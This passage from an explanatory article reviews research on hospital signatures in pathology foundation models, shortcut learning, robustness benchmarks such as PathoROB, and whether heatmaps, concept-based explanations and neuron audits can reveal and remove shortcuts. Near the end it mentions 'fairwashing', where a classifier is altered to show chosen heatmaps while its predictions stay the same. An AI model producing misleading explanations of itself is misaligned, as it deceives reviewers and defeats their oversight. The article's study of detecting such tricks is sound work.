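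A larger study by Jonah Kömen, de Jong and others followed in June 2026, with Frederick Klauschen and Klaus-Robert Müller, two authors of the 2020 tissue study, among its co-authors. According to the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, they tested 20 foundation models on about 100,000 patches from 34 centres and could identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. None of the models was fully robust. The benchmark, PathoROB, uses a different robustness index, which ignores neighbours that match a patch in both respects or in neither:

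RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours of the same class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. This index runs from 0 to 1, and the two influences are equal at 0.5, so its values cannot be compared with the earlier ratio. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that models with more training data tended to score higher.

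A foundation model can encode which hospital a slide came from without harming diagnosis, if the classifier built on it ignores that information. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers ignore it by making the hospital correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. They trained classifiers to detect breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, using slides from two Dutch hospitals and features from nine foundation models. They raised the share of cancer patches that came from the first hospital from 50% to 67%, 83% and 100%, and drew more of the normal patches from the second each time. The test set always had cancer patches only from the second hospital and normal patches only from the first.

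Accuracy fell from above 90% with balanced training data to below the 50% expected from guessing. The classifiers relied more on the hospital than on the tumour. But in the final step the hospital predicted the training labels perfectly, so nothing in the data made the tumour a better cue. The 83% step is more informative, because accuracy had already dropped significantly even though one cancer patch in six didn't fit the shortcut. Stain normalisation improved accuracy with the unbalanced sets but didn't bring it back to the balanced level.

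Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, found an effect that they had not introduced deliberately. They trained classifiers on features from eight foundation models to predict survival in colorectal cancer, then tested them on two tissue sections from each of 2,875 patients. A British laboratory had stained and scanned one section, and a Norwegian laboratory had stained the other and scanned it on five machines. Since the images of a patient show the same tumour, the predicted outcome should hardly change. For six of the models, two images of the same patient received the same classification 90% to 93% of the time. The figure was about 86% for Phikon-v2 and 80% for Hibou-L.

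Tumour detection, the task in the 2020 study, may be less affected. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* compares ten foundation models on slides from unfamiliar hospitals and scanners. The models still detected tumour in slides well, but clearly lost accuracy when sorting patches into several tissue types. Mixing the sources in cross-validation had hidden that loss.

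Developers can weaken the signature by training a model further. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, the features of Phikon-v2 formed groups that partly matched the hospital and were unrelated to whether a patch contained metastasis. Afterwards, the groups largely matched metastasis and hardly matched the hospital, although the fine-tuning data included nothing from these five hospitals.

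*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports a similar gain for seven models, whose scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.86 before the training and from 0.84 to 0.91 after it. The training pulls a patch's features towards those of the matching patch made with another combination of stain and scanner, and pushes them away from those of other patches made with that other combination. Its developers used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, which probably inflated the scores a little. At 0.91, about one in eleven of the neighbours that the index counts still comes from the same hospital but belongs to the wrong class.

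## Can heatmaps validate a medical classifier?

The case that Hägele and colleagues make for heatmaps rests on four claims:

1. A test score cannot reveal a shortcut that the test images share with the training images.
2. Someone who looks at one or a few heatmaps will recognise a shortcut that nobody suspected.
3. Developers can correct what they recognise.
4. Outside reviewers can therefore check a trained model easily, which would speed up the approval of medical products.

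The claim about test scores is nearly a matter of logic, while the study has no experiment at all on reviewers.

### Heatmaps and independent test sets

The copyright tag and the planted square show that a classifier can score well by using a shortcut. Hägele and colleagues write that a second, unbiased test set would be a costly remedy and that someone would still have to look through the classified patches to find the misleading pattern.

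Labeling slides from new patients takes work, but a test set can be much smaller than a training set. With one prediction for each of 100 new patients, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the test would probably reveal a fall from 90% to 80%. Finding the cause takes longer, but a developer can hold a model back without knowing it. If an archive records where each slide came from, developers can also keep whole hospitals out of training, as Howard and colleagues did, and test on those hospitals without new labels.

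Neither check can replace the other, because they miss different things:

| What the model relies on or lacks | Test on slides from elsewhere | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| A pen mark that one hospital puts on cancer slides | Score falls | Relevance on the mark |
| The overall tint of one hospital's slides | Score falls | Relevance on nuclei, which looks normal |
| Lymphocytes that accompany tumours everywhere | Score stays high | Relevance on lymphocytes, if the viewer can identify them |
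| A tissue type missing from training | Score falls if the new slides contain enough of it | False alarm on that tissue, if the model misclassifies it |

The test also measures how much harm a shortcut does. A developer can't tell from a heatmap that highlights a pen mark how many patients would get a wrong result.

### Can a viewer recognise an unsuspected shortcut?

Hägele and colleagues knew about each bias before they looked at the heatmaps. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the bias is not known in advance. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and gave one class in each set a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

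To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They called the network reliant if more than 85% of those images switched to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue.

They then compared heatmaps from input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The ranges below cover all four methods when the cue was a tag.

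| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network's heatmap of a tagged image, against the tag's true position | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal network's heatmap of a tagged image, against the tag's true position | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Reliant against normal network, tagged images | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Reliant against normal network, untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

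The methods highlighted a tag whether or not the network used it. On the dog photographs, input gradients scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that didn't. A developer who trusted those heatmaps could have rejected a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed when a network relied on the blurred background.

The comparison on untagged images represents the situation of a developer who has no example of the cue. It doesn't test what Hägele and colleagues claimed, because their claim is about an image that contains the shortcut. Three of the four methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42 here, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ, but a developer with a single network has no normal one to compare it with.

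Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts.

| Median rating | Normal model, uninformed | Reliant model, uninformed | Reliant model, informed |
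|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps made participants more doubtful about the model that relied on a shortcut, but not enough to reject it, even when they had been warned about shortcuts. The only participants who rejected it had been warned and also had TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept that the user names, such as "stripes", influences the prediction.

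These results don't apply directly to pathology, because a pathologist knows much better where evidence of cancer should be than most people know what distinguishes two breeds of dog. The study also didn't test LRP. Of the four methods it tested, Guided Backpropagation is the most similar to LRP. It was the best at highlighting a tag the network used, but also the most likely to highlight one the network didn't use.

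### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the similarity measures. They made heatmaps out of pure noise, and these scored 0.965 on the measure for detecting a known cue, against 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. The figures in the first of the two tables above therefore need caution, although the user study doesn't depend on them.

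Cardozo and colleagues used a classifier instead of a human viewer to judge the heatmaps. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on heatmaps from the remaining 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means the heatmaps gave it no usable information.

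On flat shapes, heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored 0.80 for a planted square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise over the whole image. On rendered 3D shapes, all three scores were at least 0.98. The classifier was nearly as accurate on 3D images that lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing odd.

Heatmaps can therefore contain traces of a shortcut that people miss. This supports automated analysis of heatmaps, but not the claim that a viewer will recognise a shortcut. The classifier also learned from dozens of networks known to rely on that cue, an advantage no developer has when a shortcut is unsuspected.

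### A repeat of the study on skin tissue

Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct support for Hägele and colleagues. In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, they adapted Hägele and colleagues' 2020 experiments to slides of skin cancer. They used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer gradient map, and report that their results confirm the earlier findings on pixel-level heatmaps.

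The confirmation was clearest when every cancer image had a small red square in the corner. The network reached 100% accuracy, and the coarse Grad-CAM map clearly highlighted the square. The finer map also highlighted it, along with cells throughout the image that mattered little to the decision. Someone who saw only the finer map might have concluded that the network also relied on cells.

Heatmaps were less useful in their test of a stain and scanner bias. All the melanoma slides came from one archive and all the other cancers from another, and the team left the colours uncorrected. The network again scored 100%. Its heatmaps highlighted the lower edge of the image in both classes, which suggested a fault but did not show that the source of the slides was the cause. Highlighted edges also appeared in the heatmaps of an unbiased network, so they were an ambiguous sign of a fault.

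Sauter and colleagues compared the heatmaps with automated concept-based explanation (ACE), which cuts images into segments, groups similar ones and measures how much each group influences the prediction. For the stain bias, ACE returned a single influential group, and all its segments came from the same archive. The team confirmed this by listing each segment's source, so this discovery also depended on source records.

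They left out the experiment on central cells because ACE discards the position of each segment. They also planted every bias themselves and judged the heatmaps by eye. The repeat therefore supports the view that heatmaps can show a localised shortcut, but it doesn't test whether a pathologist would find an unknown one.

### Removing a shortcut

Hägele and colleagues corrected biases by changing the training data. Lapuschkin's later work searches whole datasets for shortcuts and alters the trained model. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, with Lapuschkin as a corresponding author, describe a procedure called Reveal2Revise:

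1. Developers compute LRP relevance for many images of one class, both at the pixels and at a layer inside the network, and group images with similar patterns. An expert decides whether an unusual group reflects a shortcut or a rare but valid sign of disease.
2. From images with and without the shortcut, they calculate a direction h in the layer's activations that represents it. An image with activations a gets the shortcut score s = h · a.
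3. They rank the other images by this score. An expert checks those at the top, and the developers recalculate h with the corrected labels.
4. They run LRP backwards from s instead of the class score, which marks where the shortcut lies in each image.
5. They change the model to make its output less dependent on the shortcut.
6. They test it on clean images and on images of every class with the shortcut added.

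Pahde and colleagues applied this to skin photographs, images from inside the gut, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms, but not to tissue slides. Grouping the pixel heatmaps of melanoma images revealed the black circle that a microscope leaves around the picture, which always lies in the same place. Images with rulers, which skin photographs often include for scale, formed a group only when the team used relevance from inside the network instead of pixel heatmaps.

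The same approach found X-rays that the team had artificially brightened, so it might also find hospital signatures, which affect the whole image too. However, the team had brightened only 10% of the images in one class, so these stood out. When they added a burst of static to half of the electrocardiograms in one class, the affected recordings formed a group but did not look unusual. The signature of a hospital that supplied half of the cancer slides might go unnoticed for the same reason.

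The paper compares several ways to carry out step 5. One of them continues training with a penalty added to the usual loss:

L = L_class + λ (∇ₐf · h)²

Here ∇ₐf is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a small movement along h leaves the output unchanged.

Another method edits the activations directly, without training. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 1), and h is (0.8, 0.6). The shortcut score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. If clean images score 1 on average, the method subtracts 2h, which changes the activations to (1.4, −0.2) and lowers the score to 1.

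The table shows accuracy on images with the shortcut added, before and after training with the penalty. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and the vision transformer is a newer design.

| Images | Planted shortcut | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | Transformer before | Transformer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Black circle | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gut | Timestamp | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
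| Chest X-ray | Brightness | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

On clean images, accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. The penalty worked well for ResNet-50 but hardly at all for the transformer. A different penalty, applied to the pixels containing the shortcut, raised the transformer's accuracy to 0.59 on skin images and 0.54 on gut images. It used exact masks of the planted shortcuts, which a developer would not normally have. The weak results for transformers matter for pathology because foundation models such as Virchow2 and Phikon-v2 are also transformers.

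Editing activations can also remove valid information. In a third network, VGG-16, it lowered accuracy on clean skin images from 0.85 to 0.42. Editing activations only for images that appeared to contain the shortcut kept accuracy at 0.84.

Developers can correct some shortcuts after training if they have identified them. Pahde and colleagues say that experts must still validate unusual groups, inspect the images and decide what the model should unlearn.

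### Auditing individual neurons

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, including Lapuschkin, try to reduce that manual work. For each neuron, their system collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the relevant part. A second model, trained to match images with text, converts each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the neuron. An auditor can then search for "ruler" and find the neurons whose averages lie closest to that word.

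For an audit, people write one list of valid concepts and another of suspected shortcuts. The system measures how well each neuron matches the concepts on either list, and a method related to LRP estimates how much the neuron contributes to predictions. A person then needs to examine the neurons that match neither list. This goes further than searching only for suspected shortcuts because it identifies the parts of the model that nobody has accounted for.

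Dreyer and colleagues audited a VGG-16 network that separates melanoma from other skin lesions. They judged which concepts were valid partly by the ABCDE rule, which doctors use to assess a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The network had neurons for valid signs such as a blue-white veil, but also for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. It used plasters and red skin as strong evidence against melanoma.

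The team then tried removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer and, separately, retraining the network on images with artefacts pasted in at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, but only retraining greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to the artefacts. When the team added a red tint, the network with fewer neurons still had a drop of more than 20% in accuracy on lesions other than melanoma.

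One likely reason is that neurons the audit had not labelled as shortcuts also carried the information. If so, an inventory of neurons can look complete and still miss much of what the model relies on. The repair test exposed the problem because it measured predictions on altered images, and a list of concepts cannot replace that measurement.

### Could outside reviewers rely on heatmaps?

Hägele and colleagues suggest that heatmaps could speed up the approval of medical products because external reviewers "can easily validate trained models", but they do not test this. The pathologist in their study marked cells for the team's measurements and did not decide whether to approve a model.

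Outside reviewers have a harder task than developers. They may not know how the developer assembled the data, and they need images that contain the shortcut. They also depend on the developer's honesty. Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote the tissue study, also co-wrote a 2020 paper on "fairwashing" showing that a developer can alter a classifier to produce chosen heatmaps without changing its predictions on ordinary data. A reviewer could guard against this by testing the classifier on altered images.

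Regulators have not made heatmaps a general condition of approval. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats many medical devices as high-risk systems. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough that the organisations deploying them can interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it does not prescribe a method of explanation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's non-binding draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends performance tests on data independent of the development data, with results for different groups of patients. Such tests are closer to the independent test set that Hägele and colleagues hoped to avoid than to an inspection of heatmaps.

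Evidence from clinicians would help show how much heatmaps add. Sauter and colleagues, some of whom work in a hospital dermatology department, found concept-based explanations of tissue less intuitive than they had expected, and left the question of clinicians' trust and acceptance to later research. A direct test could adapt the design of Adebayo and colleagues by giving pathologists tissue classifiers, some with hidden shortcuts and some without, and comparing which ones they approve when shown heatmaps with which ones they approve when shown only test scores.
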